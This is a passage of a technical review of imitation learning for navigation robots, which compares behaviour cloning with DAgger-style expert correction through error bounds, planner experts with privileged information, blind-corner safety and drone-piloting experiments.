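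Under the same conditions, the corresponding bound for DAgger is uT log|Π| / n, which is no better than cloning's unless u is well below 1. Without further assumptions, no method that queries the expert online can improve on cloning with logarithmic loss. For every n and T, Foster and colleagues construct a task with two situations, two actions, two candidate policies and u = 1, in which any method is expected to do worse than the expert by at least a constant times T/n, even if it can query the expert throughout.

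The result has three conditions. First, the candidate policies must include the expert's own (realisability). Second, the robot must use one policy for the whole trip. With a separate policy for every time step, as in Forward Training, log|Π| grows with T, so cloning's error grows quadratically again while DAgger's stays at uT. This exception matters little in practice because almost all robots use a single policy. Third, the expert must always choose the same action in the same situation. If the expert acts partly at random, the error shrinks as 1/√n, and the number of demonstrations needed may grow with T². Querying the expert online does not generally fix this either.

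Foster and colleagues also tested cloning on runs of different lengths, with rewards rescaled so that longer runs were not worth more. The gap between the clone's reward and the expert's did not grow with run length for a simulated two-legged walker or an Atari game. It grew only mildly in a driving game with obstacles, which was the closest of their tasks to navigation. It did grow in a bracket-matching task, where longer strings also required a more complicated expert. In the walker experiment, the learner's network had the same architecture as the expert's, so it was certain to be able to represent the expert.

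The theorem's conditions did not hold for the kart. The kart's policy steered by a weighted sum of pixels, which a person does not do, and its training minimised squared error in continuous joystick values. Cloning's failure there is therefore compatible with the theorem.

Foster and colleagues also describe cases in which interaction still helps, using small examples that they call somewhat contrived. In one, the expert's first action is random and very complicated, but its second action corrects for any first action in a simple way. Behaviour cloning has to learn the complicated first action. DAgger can get it wrong and learn the simple correction, which takes far fewer runs. Interaction can reduce the number of runs similarly if the expert scores how bad each action would be instead of naming only the best one. In a third example, the robot can visit a place that reveals which of two policies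 the expert is following. The expert never goes there, so demonstrations do not include it, and ordinary DAgger does not deliberately explore to find it.

### Paying for labels instead of runs

Runs differ in how much work they take, which a count of runs doesn't show. To relabel a run, the expert has to provide T labels, many of them redundant, as in the corridor example.

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted individual labels. Their variant of DAgger, called STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one moment of the run at random, asks the expert for a single label and updates the policy before the next run. After N labels, the extra cost is at most about uT log|Π| / N. N recorded decisions make only N/T demonstrations, for which Foster and colleagues' bound is T² log|Π| / N. Under the same assumptions of realisability and a consistent expert, STAGGER's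 bound is smaller, again by a factor of T/u.

The bounds on extra cost below omit constants and minor terms. |Π₁| is the number of candidate policies for a single time step.

| Starting point | Cloning | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate ε per decision | T²ε | uTε |
| n runs, one policy throughout | T log\|Π\| / n | uT log\|Π\| / n |
| n runs, a separate policy for each step | T² log\|Π₁\| / n | uT log\|Π₁\| / n |
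| N labels, one policy throughout | T² log\|Π\| / N | uT log\|Π\| / N |

Labelling on request usually takes more effort per decision than recording the expert's driving. If it takes C times as much, then under Li and Zhang's bound, correction is better when C is well below T/u. With T = 200 and u = 2, the threshold is 100, so correction could still be better even if each label took many times longer. At the cliff edge, where u = 200, the threshold is 1, and correction has no advantage for any realistic C.

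STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labels on several of four simulated walking and running tasks, each with 1,000 decisions per run, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. Li and Zhang ignore the effort of driving, which is negligible in a simulator. At one label per trip, the corridor robot would need 1,200 trips to collect 1,200 labels, so engineers would probably want more than one label from each.

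Li and Zhang also show why it helps to begin with demonstrations. In a task they designed, the expert travels along a cliff edge, where any wrong action is fatal, and occasionally moves onto a safe slope. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area that the expert never enters. A robot trained by behaviour cloning therefore has no example of leaving the rest area and may stay there until the run ends. A learner that starts without demonstrations keeps falling off the edge and rarely gets far enough to learn anything else.

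The combined method, WARM-STAGGER, learns how to act at the edge from demonstrations and how to leave the rest area from a few questions to the expert. On this task, it provably can match the expert with a small fraction of the labelling effort that either source would need alone. In a simulation with 200 edge situations, starting from 800 recorded decisions worked well, but with only 200 the robot still had to fall off the edge to learn how to act there. DAgger's usual first round, in which the expert drives, provides a similar start.

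### Learners that cannot copy the expert

Realisability is the condition most likely to fail for robots. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. A human driver understands hand gestures that a car's sensors may miss, an expert program in simulation may have information that the real robot lacks, and a humanoid robot's body does not move like a person's. Even two robots of the same model differ because of wear and small manufacturing faults. More data does not remove the resulting error, because no setting of the learner's weights reproduces the expert.

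Without realisability, cloning loses the guarantee that made it competitive. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) compare the learner's runs with the expert's using squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They prove that, even with unlimited demonstrations, the distance for cloning with logarithmic loss can be on the order of T times that of the best available policy. On a 200-step trip, a small, unavoidable mismatch could therefore become large.

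Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that a different way of choosing a policy from the same demonstrations avoids this growth, but it has to compare candidate policies over whole runs and takes an impractical amount of computation. Their limit applies to every method that fits the policy one time step at a time. This includes Forward Training, which queries the expert, so interaction alone doesn't prevent the growth. But the task used in that part of the proof has a mismatch of only 2⁻ᵀ, far too small to matter at T = 200, and they leave open whether a more realistic task would give the same result. They also measure similarity to the expert's runs rather than task cost, and a robot can differ from the expert in many ways without increasing that cost.

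DAgger's bound still applies to a limited learner, but ε_N now has a floor. Suppose the best available policy disagrees with the expert in 5 per cent of the situations the learners reach. With T = 200 and u = 2, the leading term is 20, which is poor but still informative. The cloning bound at the same error rate is 2,000, which is uninformative because the total cost of a trip cannot exceed 200.

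It also matters which 5 per cent the learner gets wrong. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that a learner bound to make some mistakes has to interact with the world to find out which ones are serious. They compare the expert's route to a tightrope that the learner may be unable to walk. DAgger lets the robot leave that route and collects a label wherever it ends up, but the label is still the expert's action. It doesn't show whether the learner can carry out that action, or how bad the result would be if the learner got it slightly wrong.

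Experiments with deliberately simple learners are consistent with this. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) describes training small, readable programs to copy stronger experts. DAgger produced better programs than behaviour cloning did, but on simulated robot-control tasks they performed worse than the experts on average.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner that can interact with the expert can succeed without being able to represent the expert's policy. It only needs to represent the expert's *value function*, which gives the expected total reward from taking an action and then letting the expert drive. Suppose the expert passes a pillar sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, following an intricate habit, and both sides are equally good. To copy the policy,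 the learner has to learn that habit, but to represent the value function it only has to learn that both sides are fine and that driving straight ahead is bad.

Their algorithm, OVI, queries the expert along the learner's own runs and trains the policy to do well under every value function the learner can represent. They prove that no method using demonstrations alone can do as well under the same assumption. In simulated control tasks, they gave the expert a network 64 units wide and shrank the learner's. OVI did better than cloning and DAgger, by the widest margin when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

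This supports interaction more strongly than it supports DAgger itself, which still trains the policy to copy the habit. The guarantee also requires many questions to the expert, and their number grows with the fifth power of T even when the total reward for a run has a fixed limit.

### Continuous steering commands

Counting every disagreement as a full error works when the robot chooses from a finite set of actions. But the corridor robot's rate of turn is a continuous number, and a learner will almost never output exactly the same number as the expert. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a policy can be accurate to within 1/n after n examples and still disagree with the expert every time. In that case ε = 1, and with u = 2 the cloning bound is 40,000 and DAgger's leading term is 400. Neither bound is informative,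 because the trip's total cost cannot exceed 200.

The learner's extra cost over the expert can be bounded using the size of each error. Suppose a wrong command adds at most L times its size to the cost of the rest of the trip. Comparing trips that differ in who makes one decision, and repeating this for every decision, shows that the total extra cost is at most L times the total size of the errors. For expert correction, the comparison has the learner drive first and the expert take over, so the errors are those on the learner's trips and L depends on how well the expert recovers. For behaviour cloning, the expert drives first and the learner takes over, so the errors are those on the expert's trips and L depends on how well the learner recovers after a small push. An engineer can choose an expert who recovers well, but ordinary demonstrations give little evidence about whether the learner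 does.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this gap can be very large even in systems where disturbances die away quickly, both when the robot is left alone and when the expert drives. In such systems, if the learned policy is smooth and has no randomness that depends on the situation, its error can grow like 1.05ᵀ, up to a limit set by how smooth the policy is. This factor is about 17,000 at T = 200 and 300 million at T = 400. The result covers every method whose only data are the expert's runs, even if the method is also given the task's reward.

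A simplified version shows the mechanism. Let x be the robot's displacement from its path, and suppose that it changes by the rule

xₜ₊₁ = ξ × 1.05 × xₜ + aₜ

where a is the command and ξ is either +1 or −1. The expert knows ξ and cancels any displacement at once, so after the first moment the recordings show x = 0 and a = 0, and they contain almost nothing about ξ. Near the path, a smooth learner responds roughly in proportion to the displacement, with a = kx. Each step then multiplies x by k + 1.05 or k − 1.05, depending on ξ. Whatever k the learner has, one of these is at least 1.05 in size. If the learner is unlucky, a displacement of one millimetre becomes 17 metres in 200 steps. This simplified system is unstable when left alone. The full proof uses systems of two or more dimensions that settle by themselves, but the learner is in the same position, unable to tell two possible worlds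 apart.

One correction would be enough to tell them apart. If the expert labels a situation where the robot is a little to one side, the direction of the command reveals ξ. Relabelling provides this kind of data, which steady demonstrations lack.

Some of that protection is possible without an expert on call. Plain cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's runs are spread widely enough around the path, and DART spreads them by adding noise to the expert's commands. More complicated policies can also help. On a system built to be difficult, Simchowitz and colleagues found that a diffusion policy did better than ordinary cloning, and better still when it committed to 4 or 8 actions at a time. Ordinary cloning's validation loss fell during training while its error on the real task rose. But if the system is unstable without control and has enough dimensions, no policy learned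 from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential error growth, which can be as fast as 2ᵀ.

These are worst cases, and the two-legged walker in Foster and colleagues' experiments showed no such growth even though its actions were also continuous. A slow wheeled robot is probably far from the worst case. With a fixed heading error, it drifts sideways at a steady rate, as in the corridor example, and the drift does not multiply at every step. A small drone or a walking robot is more exposed to such growth because it needs constant correction to stay upright.

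### When correction should help a navigation robot

For a navigation robot, the main condition is that the expert can bring it back, at little added cost, from the places it reaches, so that u is much smaller than T. Long, slow trips through wide spaces meet this condition, but routes beside stairs or traffic do not. Engineers can roughly estimate u before collecting any labels. They can place the robot off its path at several points, or give it one wrong command, then let the expert take over and compare the cost with that of an undisturbed trip.

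Correction also has to provide training data that demonstrations lack. It should help a great deal if the expert always drives close to the same line. More demonstrations may work just as well if the expert's runs already wander widely, the expert is consistent, and the learner's network is large enough to copy the expert. A learner too limited to copy the expert everywhere can still benefit from correction, provided it can carry out the recoveries.

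The remaining condition is that each label, including the robot's driving time, should take well below T/u times the effort of a recorded decision. Labelling by hand can take a person a lot of effort. With a planning program, the effort is close to that of an ordinary demonstration, because computing an action takes the same work whether or not the robot carries it out.

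## Planners as the expert, and what they see that the robot does not

Much navigation research uses a planning program as the expert because it can produce labels with little effort. In a simulator, the program has an exact map of the building and the robot's exact position, and it can compute a route to the goal from anywhere the robot ends up. It also gives the same answer every time the robot is in the same place, as DAgger requires.

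The learner has no such map. It has to choose the same actions from a camera image, and sometimes nothing in the image explains the action.

### One relabelling step

Suppose the corridor robot is in a simulator. It has drifted 30 centimetres to the left, and a trolley stands two metres ahead on the same side. Unlike ALVINN's recovery formula, a planner can take the trolley into account when it labels the situation:

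1. The simulator gives the planner the robot's true position and heading, along with a map that divides the floor into free and blocked cells.
2. The planner widens every obstacle by 25 centimetres, half the robot's width, so that it can treat the robot as a single point.
3. It finds the shortest route to the goal through the free cells, which here passes to the right of the trolley.
4. A controller turns the start of that route into an action in the learner's format, such as a right turn of 15 degrees or a waypoint half a metre away.
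5. The software stores this action with the camera image, lidar scan and goal that the learner received. It leaves out the map and the true position.

The learner's own command then moves the robot, and the software repeats the steps from wherever the robot ends up.

A common choice for step 3 is a search method called A* (pronounced "A star"). For each cell n, it computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the length of the best path found so far from the robot to that cell, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance left, such as the straight-line distance to the goal. A* always extends the path through the cell with the lowest f, so it spends little time on cells that lead away from the goal. If h never overestimates, the route it returns is the shortest on the grid.

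*GN0* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes two labels from each A* route: a series of waypoints, and one move from a short list (forward 25 centimetres, turn 15 degrees left or right, or stop). To choose the move, a controller tries out short sequences of moves and picks the one that stays closest to the route. A learner may also reach the goal and then hover around it, which a good demonstration never shows. If it spends ten more steps in the goal area without stopping, the simulator ends the run and labels the last situation "stop".

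They collected 284,000 labelled situations in this way. A person who labelled one every second would need 79 hours.

### Results in simulated buildings

*DAgger Diffusion Navigation* (Shi, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared DAgger directly with behaviour cloning. The simulated robot follows written directions through scanned buildings, for example out of a closet, into a hallway and past a cabinet. Its diffusion policy takes colour and depth images from all around the robot and outputs the next waypoint. The expert is a program that picks the point within a set radius that has the shortest walking distance to the recorded demonstration. If the robot strays, the expert's labels therefore lead it back to the route in the directions.

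Training began with behaviour cloning and continued with five rounds of DAgger. The cloned policy finished within three metres of the goal in 21.0 per cent of runs and had 238 collisions per run. A typical demonstration has only about 55 steps, so the policy probably spent much of each run pushing against obstacles. When the expert made one decision in ten during DAgger training, success rose to 83.3 per cent and collisions fell to 14 per run. When the expert made three decisions in four, success reached only 63.8 per cent. That fits the earlier argument against letting the expert drive too often, though Shi and colleagues did not test a version in which the expert never drove.

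The size of the gain calls for some caution because DAgger trained on five rounds of data that the clone never had. Each model was also trained and tested in a single building. Most of the published success rates equal a whole number divided by 15 or 21, which suggests about that many test runs per building.

*GN0* tests the same idea in buildings the robot has not visited. Its policy is a vision-language model, a large network that takes in images and text, and training has up to three stages: copying A* demonstrations, DAgger, and reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates for the version with only a forward camera.

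| Training | Familiar buildings | New buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 26.1% | 29.4% |
| Demonstrations and DAgger | 41.9% | 28.1% |
| Demonstrations and reinforcement learning | 26.5% | 37.8% |
| All three | 46.9% | 38.9% |

DAgger greatly improved success in familiar buildings, where reinforcement learning without it made almost no difference. DAgger alone did not help in new buildings. The pattern was the same for a second version that also received an overhead picture of its surroundings. DAgger alone raised this version's success rate from 23.6 to 47.6 per cent in familiar buildings but left it at about 28 per cent in new ones. DAgger was still useful in new buildings as preparation for reinforcement learning, which reached 38.5 per cent after DAgger and 32.4 per cent without it.

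*IndustryNav* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports the drop in new buildings. The team built 24 simulated warehouses with moving forklifts, robots and workers. Their A* planner works from an overhead image, while the learner receives a depth image from its own viewpoint and the coordinates of itself and the goal. One learner, tested in six warehouses missing from its training data, reached the goal in 6 of 24 tasks. Another learner, which had trained in those warehouses on different routes, reached it in 11.

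*IndustryNav* also counts a forward move as a collision if it covers less than 95 per cent of the commanded distance. In unfamiliar warehouses, 29.6 per cent of the learner's forward moves counted as collisions, compared with 16.1 per cent in familiar ones. Over all 24 warehouses, a learner that had trained in them reached the goal in 52.1 per cent of runs, and 12.3 per cent of its forward moves counted as collisions. The planner reached the goal in every run, with a collision rate of 5.6 per cent.

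These figures show how well a robot can copy a planner. They do not isolate the benefit of correction, because the experiment had no separate behaviour-cloning baseline and the paper describes the learner as DAgger in some places and behaviour cloning in others. The performance of a policy trained by reinforcement learning dropped about as much in the unfamiliar warehouses, so the difficulty with new layouts is not unique to imitation. A planner can label any number of situations in the buildings engineers have modelled, but both experiments suggest that the variety of buildings limits the robot sooner than the number of labels does.

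Some policies of this kind have moved from simulators to physical robots. *SPOC* (2024) shows a robot working in real rooms after it learned to find and fetch household objects by imitating shortest-path experts in simulation. The *GN0* policy, trained without data from real robots, drove a wheeled robot and a humanoid along indoor routes, making up to five decisions a second on a large graphics processor. The *GN0* paper describes three of these routes but gives no success rate.

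### Two identical corridors

In the trolley example, the camera shows the trolley, so the learner can link the planner's right turn to it. Now suppose the robot comes to a junction with two corridors that look the same and bend after a few metres. Beyond the bends, one corridor leads to the goal and boxes block the other. Each corridor is the open one in half of all runs.

The planner's map shows which corridor is open, so it labels the junction "left" in half the runs and "right" in the other half, but the camera image is the same every time. A policy trained on these labels to minimise squared error will output the average of left and right, and drive at the wall between the corridors. A policy that outputs a probability for each action will give left and right 50 per cent each. A diffusion policy, like the one in *DAgger Diffusion Navigation*, can commit to one side, but it still has no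 information about which side is open.

Suppose the camera can see past both bends from a spot one metre off the route. At half a metre per second, going there and back takes 4 seconds. Driving ten metres into the blocked corridor and back takes 40 seconds, so choosing a corridor at random wastes 20 seconds on average. Looking first is clearly better. But the planner never does it, because its map already shows which corridor is blocked, so the training data contain no examples of it.

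Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, call such experts "impossibly good", since no learner without their information can reproduce what they do. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the expert's policy and the learner's best copy of it the *imitation gap*, and they give a formula for that copy. Write s for the full situation, including what only the planner has access to, and o for what the learner observes. If the learner can represent any policy based on o, perfect training with the logarithmic loss produces

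π(o) = E[π*(s) | o]

which is the average of the expert's choices over every situation that looks like o to the learner. At the junction, that average is half left and half right.

A coin flip is also worse when the robot repeats it at every decision. Weihs and colleagues describe a robot that starts in the middle of a row of squares, with the goal at one end and a view of only the nearest squares. The sensible plan is to walk to one end and turn back if the goal is not there. A shortest-path expert knows where the goal is and heads straight for it, so a robot trained to copy the expert steps left or right at random until it sees an end. If each end is 20 squares away and the robot can see one square ahead, the sensible plan takes 39 steps on average. The robot that copies the expert takes an average of 19², or 361, steps just to see either end.

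Their second example has a safe choice that the expert never uses. A robot faces N doors. The first has a combination lock and a reward of 1 behind it. The others open freely: one of them, chosen at random for each run, hides a reward of 2, and each of the rest hides a penalty of 2. A robot that cannot tell the free doors apart should learn the combination and collect its 1 every time. The expert knows which door holds the 2 and opens it directly, so its copy picks a free door at random and has an expected score of

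−2(N − 3)/(N − 1)

With four doors that is −0.67. In the experiment, imitation alone scored −0.59, in a category that included a version of DAgger.

### Why more labels do not help

The formula for the copied policy does not depend on the number of labels. With ten labels from the junction, chance might produce seven lefts and three rights, and the learner would turn left too often. With ten thousand, it would turn left almost exactly half the time, but its choice on any given run would still be random.

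DAgger collects the planner's labels in the states the learner visits, which helps after the junction. If the learner enters the blocked corridor and reaches the boxes, the planner labels the correct action as turning round, and the boxes are now visible to the learner. But at the junction, the planner still gives different labels for observations that look the same to the learner, so the error rate ε_N cannot fall to zero. The same is true for any learner that cannot copy the expert.

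*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation*, a review from January 2026, describes the same problem outside robotics. In its experiment on hospital admissions, a program must accept or reject patients before it knows who will arrive later. One expert could see the future arrivals and rejected the fewest patients, but according to the review, copying it hurts the learned policy "regardless of learning quality", because the policy has to decide without that knowledge.

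Having the planner score every option at the junction, instead of giving only its best action, still favours guessing a corridor over looking first, even though looking first would save 16 seconds over the whole trip. Suppose each option's score is the time lost if the robot takes it for a tenth of a second and the planner then drives. A tenth of a second down the wrong corridor loses 0.2 seconds, there and back, and the corridor is wrong half the time, so guessing loses 0.1 seconds on average. A tenth of a second towards the lookout spot always loses 0.2 seconds. The view from the lookout does not improve the score, because the planner is assumed to take over straight afterwards and it already has the map.

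This is a known limitation of QMDP, an approximation that chooses each action as if all uncertainty will disappear one step later. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 proof that one form of interactive imitation learning converges to QMDP, even when the learner remembers its whole history.

### When memory helps

The robot can still do reasonably well if it drives down the left corridor, finds the boxes, and remembers them. Without memory, it may return to the junction, see the same image as before, and drive back into the blocked corridor. A robot that remembers the boxes can learn from the planner's labels to go right after finding the left corridor blocked.

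Swamy and colleagues studied the case where a hidden fact, such as which corridor is open, stays the same throughout a run and shows up gradually in what the learner observes. They proved that a learner trained on its own runs can then come to match the expert's average performance over a long run, as long as it can recover from its early mistakes. They offer this as part of the explanation for why walking robots and self-driving cars have learned successfully from better-informed experts.

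Behaviour cloning often fails in the same conditions, because the clone wrongly treats its own past actions as evidence about its surroundings. Suppose the expert picks the open corridor 95 per cent of the time. In its demonstrations, a robot that has just turned left is nearly always in the open corridor, so a clone with memory learns to treat a left turn as strong evidence that left is open. When the clone is driving, it chooses left or right at random, so its turn gives no evidence about which corridor is open.

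The clone and a learner trained on its own runs respond differently to a sign marking the left corridor as closed. If such signs are right 80 per cent of the time, seeing one multiplies the odds that left is open by 0.2/0.8, or a quarter. The clone starts from odds of 19 to 1 because it treats its own turn as evidence that left is open. The sign lowers those odds to 4.75 to 1, or an 83 per cent belief, so the clone carries on into the boxes. The learner starts from even odds and ends at 20 per cent, so it turns back.

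In general, let c be the hidden fact and h the history of situations and actions so far. Swamy and colleagues show that the clone's belief is

p(c | h) ∝ p(c) Π π*(aᵢ | c, sᵢ) P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

where P is the chance of each observed change in the situation. (The starting situation does not depend on c and drops out.) Training on the learner's own runs removes the factor π*(aᵢ | c, sᵢ), the chance that the expert would have taken each action. That factor applies at every decision, so a clone that keeps going left becomes more and more certain that left is correct. Researchers call the resulting behaviour *latching*, and have reported it in learned steering, braking and acceleration.

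To test this, Swamy and colleagues simulated a choice between five options, one of them correct, with unreliable feedback after every choice. In some settings, the clone picked an option at random and was still repeating it after 2,000 steps, so it was right in only a fifth of runs. A small change in the reliability of the expert or the feedback could make the clone fail where it had succeeded. The learner trained on its own runs matched the expert in every setting where the feedback carried any information. Cloning worked in more settings when the expert was less reliable, because the expert's actions were then weaker evidence of which option was correct. In simulated control tasks, giving clones their history made them worse.

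A navigation robot can benefit from a short memory. Shi and colleagues found that their policy succeeded in 49.5 per cent of runs when it received only the current observation and in 91.4 per cent when it received the latest three. With five, the success rate fell to 74.3 per cent, perhaps because older images recorded the robot stuck or turning in place.

Memory also appears to explain a result in *SPOC*. In one example, the robot searches three rooms and a hallway before it finds a house plant, although its experts took the shortest path and never searched. This may be because a shortest path usually leaves a room that does not contain the target. A robot that learns this pattern and remembers which rooms it has seen could search by moving on to new ones.

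Memory has two limits, however. First, the robot still has to guess the first time it reaches the junction, and the guarantee covers only its average performance over a long run. A 40-second mistake hardly matters in a day's work, but it doubles the length of a 40-second trip, and a first guess that leads down a stairwell ends the run. Second, past observations reveal little about a hidden fact that changes constantly and is visible only for a moment. The boxes will probably still be there in a minute, but a person walking behind the next corner will be in a different place on every trip.

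### Blind corners

The information gap becomes dangerous at the corner. Suppose a delivery robot drives at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second per second. Its stopping distance is v²/2b, where v is speed and b is braking rate, or 2 metres. At a certain corner, the robot cannot see a person until they are 1 metre away, so if it arrives at full speed, it will hit them at about 1.4 metres per second even if it brakes at once.

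A planner that knows everyone's position takes a blind corner at full speed when nobody is there and slows down well in advance when somebody is. If somebody is there on one pass in a hundred, 99 per cent of the labels before the corner are for full speed and 1 per cent are for slowing down, but the robot's camera image is the same in both cases. A policy that picks the most likely action will always take the corner at full speed, and one that outputs the average speed will be barely slower. A robot that passes the corner a hundred times a day would hit someone about once a day.

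When the person comes into view, DAgger adds a label to brake. The robot can learn this label perfectly and still not stop in time, because the mistake was its speed two metres earlier. The gap caused a large disagreement at the junction, but here the learner agrees with the planner on 99 passes out of 100, so the surrogate loss gives little warning before a collision.

A planner with less information can be just as incautious. A program that plans on a fixed floor plan, with no people in it, will label every corner "full speed". Even the planner in *IndustryNav*, which works from an overhead view of the warehouse, did not keep clear of moving traffic. It reached every goal whether the forklifts and workers were still or moving, but its blocked moves rose from 3.0 per cent when they were still to 5.5 per cent when they moved. Near-miss warnings, which the researchers counted whenever enough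 of the view ahead lay within the distance the robot was about to drive plus 40 centimetres, rose from 0.3 to 10.0 per cent of frames. A collision does not end a run in their simulator, so a robot can hit things on the way to the goal and still count as a success.

Shortest routes also pass as close to obstacles as the planner allows. In *IndustryNav*, the planner widens each obstacle by 60 centimetres. If the margin is small, the labelled routes pass close to shelves, which is safe for a controller that knows exact positions but less safe for a learner that has to judge distance from an image.

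### Giving the planner less information

The most direct remedy is to make the expert's information more like the learner's. Weihs and colleagues tested this in a two-dimensional version of the row of squares, varying how far the expert and the learner could see and training 25 learners for each pair of ranges. The learner came close to the best result possible for its range when both could see equally far, but did much worse when the expert could see even slightly farther. The widest gap was not always the most harmful.

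For a navigation robot, the equivalent is a planner that uses only the parts of the map the robot has already seen. The simulator still does the labelling, but the planner now has to choose at the junction with the same information as the robot. A planner that treats unseen floor as free will pick a corridor and turn back when it meets the boxes, so the learner learns to guess and then backtrack. To produce the label "look first", the planner has to weigh the possible layouts and account for what the robot would learn by looking, which takes far more computation than A*.

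Walsman and colleagues set out conditions that an expert must meet before a learner can recover the best policy available to it from the expert's advice alone. The row of squares shows why such conditions are needed, since the shortest-path expert gives correct advice in every run but the learner trained to copy it still wanders.

*Better than Your Teacher* (2024), a paper on language-model agents, expresses the trade-off as a performance bound. An expert with more information performs better and recovers more easily from the learner's mistakes, but the learner can reproduce less of what it does. The paper therefore proposes a compromise, a constrained expert. Its actions are as close as possible to the well-informed expert's while staying within a set distance of those of an expert with only the learner's information. At the junction, an expert without the map would look first. The constrained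 expert would mostly look first too, with a slight preference for the corridor that happens to be open.

The method needs an expert that can navigate well without the map, and for robots that may be the hardest part to build. A shortest-path planner gives engineers an expert that has the map without extra work, but they still have to build the one that lacks it.

Engineers can instead give the robot more information. In an experiment in *IndustryNav*, Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, reached the goal in 59.4 per cent of runs using its camera, coordinates and a short memory. When it also had an overhead map, it reached the goal in 81.3 per cent. The researchers left the map out of the standard test because a current one can be hard to obtain in a working warehouse.

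### Copying only where copying works

Weihs and colleagues keep the well-informed expert but stop copying it where the learner lacks the information to do so. Their method, ADVISOR, trains a second, auxiliary policy purely by imitation. Where the auxiliary policy can predict the expert's action, the main policy imitates too. Where it cannot, the main policy learns by reinforcement learning from the task's own reward. The loss in each situation is

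w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (reinforcement learning loss)

and the weight w shrinks as the auxiliary policy's prediction moves away from the expert's choice. For a planner that always names a single action, the formula for the weight reduces to w = p^α, where p is the probability that the auxiliary policy gives to that action and α is a number that the engineers choose.

With α = 4, a plain stretch of corridor where p = 0.99 gets a weight of 0.96, so the robot learns almost entirely by copying. At the junction, where p = 0.5, the weight drops to 0.06 and nearly all the learning comes from reward. If reward falls with every second lost, the robot can discover the lookout spot by trial and error, which it would never do by copying.

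In the experiment with the doors, ADVISOR scored 1, the maximum. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, and combinations that did not adjust the weight to the situation scored −0.17. Weihs and colleagues designed that task to expose the imitation gap, so two standard navigation tasks are a fairer test. In the first, the robot receives the coordinates of its goal. ADVISOR succeeded in 88.2 per cent of runs, reinforcement learning in 79.0 and imitation in 76.7. In the second, the robot has to find a type of object without being given its location, which the planner has. Imitation succeeded in only 13.6 per cent of runs, compared with 31.6 for reinforcement learning and 29.9 for ADVISOR. ADVISOR learned faster, however, reaching 22.7 per cent after a tenth of the training, when reinforcement learning had reached 11.1.

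The contrast between the two tasks suggests that we can roughly predict how much the gap will matter from how much the instruction reveals about where to go. Directions such as "turn right in the hallway" specify what to do at a junction, and coordinates at least indicate which way the goal lies. An instruction to find a mug provides neither, so copying a planner that has the mug's position is much less useful.

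Walsman and colleagues also use the task's reward when the expert does not meet their conditions. Their algorithm, ELF Distillation (Explorer Learning from Follower), outperformed several strong alternatives in small grid worlds and in environments based on the video game Doom.

A planner can still influence what the robot learns after reward is added. The reinforcement learning stage in *GN0* penalizes collisions, but it also rewards staying close to a reference path and penalizes move sequences that are longer or shorter than the reference. If the planner supplied the reference, a robot that first went to look round a corner would score lower for both path and length.

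ADVISOR would not reliably fix the blind corner either. On the 99 passes when nobody is there, the auxiliary policy predicts "full speed" with near certainty, so the imitation weight is 0.96 and the main policy keeps copying the planner. The reward guides training only on the rare pass when a person is behind the corner.

The safer course for corners is to change the labels. Engineers can hide from the planner anyone the robot could not see, and have it assume that a person may be standing just out of view. If the nearest hidden spot is a distance d away, the planner should then keep its speed below

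√(2bd)

so that the robot can always stop in time for someone standing still. For the delivery robot, with d = 1 metre, the limit is 1.4 metres per second, and a person walking towards the robot would require a lower one. The planner now slows down at every blind corner, whether or not anyone is there. The learner can copy this, because the corner itself is visible in the camera image. Over the last two metres, the lower speed costs the robot about 0.4 seconds.

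## People as the expert: delay, overcorrection and blind spots

A person who labels from the robot's camera image has little information that the learner lacks, which removes most of the gap that exists when the expert is a planner. But people react late, turn too hard when the robot does not respond to their commands, and overlook things that are barely visible in a poor image. An early test of DAgger on a real robot had all of these problems.

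### A drone among trees

In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) taught a 420-gram quadcopter to fly through woodland. The drone was 30 centimetres across and had one forward-facing camera. It flew forward at a fixed speed and height, and the policy controlled only how fast it moved left or right.

Ten times a second, a separate computer sent the drone a command. To compute it, software divided the latest image into a grid of overlapping windows, 15 across and 7 down, and described the edges, texture and apparent motion in each window with 58 numbers. Nine more numbers covered the drone's recent commands, sideways drift and change of heading. The policy was a weighted sum of all these numbers. After each round, the researchers found the weights w from the whole dataset with one formula:

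w = (XᵀX + R)⁻¹Xᵀy

Each row of X describes one image, y lists the pilot's commands, and R penalises large weights. DAgger's guarantee holds for this kind of loss.

The pilot flew the drone in round one, and the data, like the corridor recordings, contained no hard turns close to an obstacle. In rounds two and three the learner flew, while the pilot's joystick commands were added to the dataset but did not control the drone.

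### Steering a drone that does not respond

A pilot flying a drone sees the view turn and eases off the joystick. When the learner is flying and the pilot only provides labels, moving the joystick doesn't change the view. Ross and colleagues found that pilots labelling this way could easily tell whether to go left or right but often turned too far, and they warn that a learner that copies such labels can get worse quickly. To help pilots judge their turns, they added a line to the screen that moved left or right with the joystick to show roughly where the command would take the drone. Pilots gave better labels with the line, although the view still did not respond to their commands.

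Delay was harder to deal with. A drone flying at 1.5 metres per second covers 75 centimetres in the half second that a pilot might take to react. During that time the computer records five labels, each pairing a new image with a command that suited an older one. If the drone suddenly turns towards a tree, the command in those five labels is still to fly straight on.

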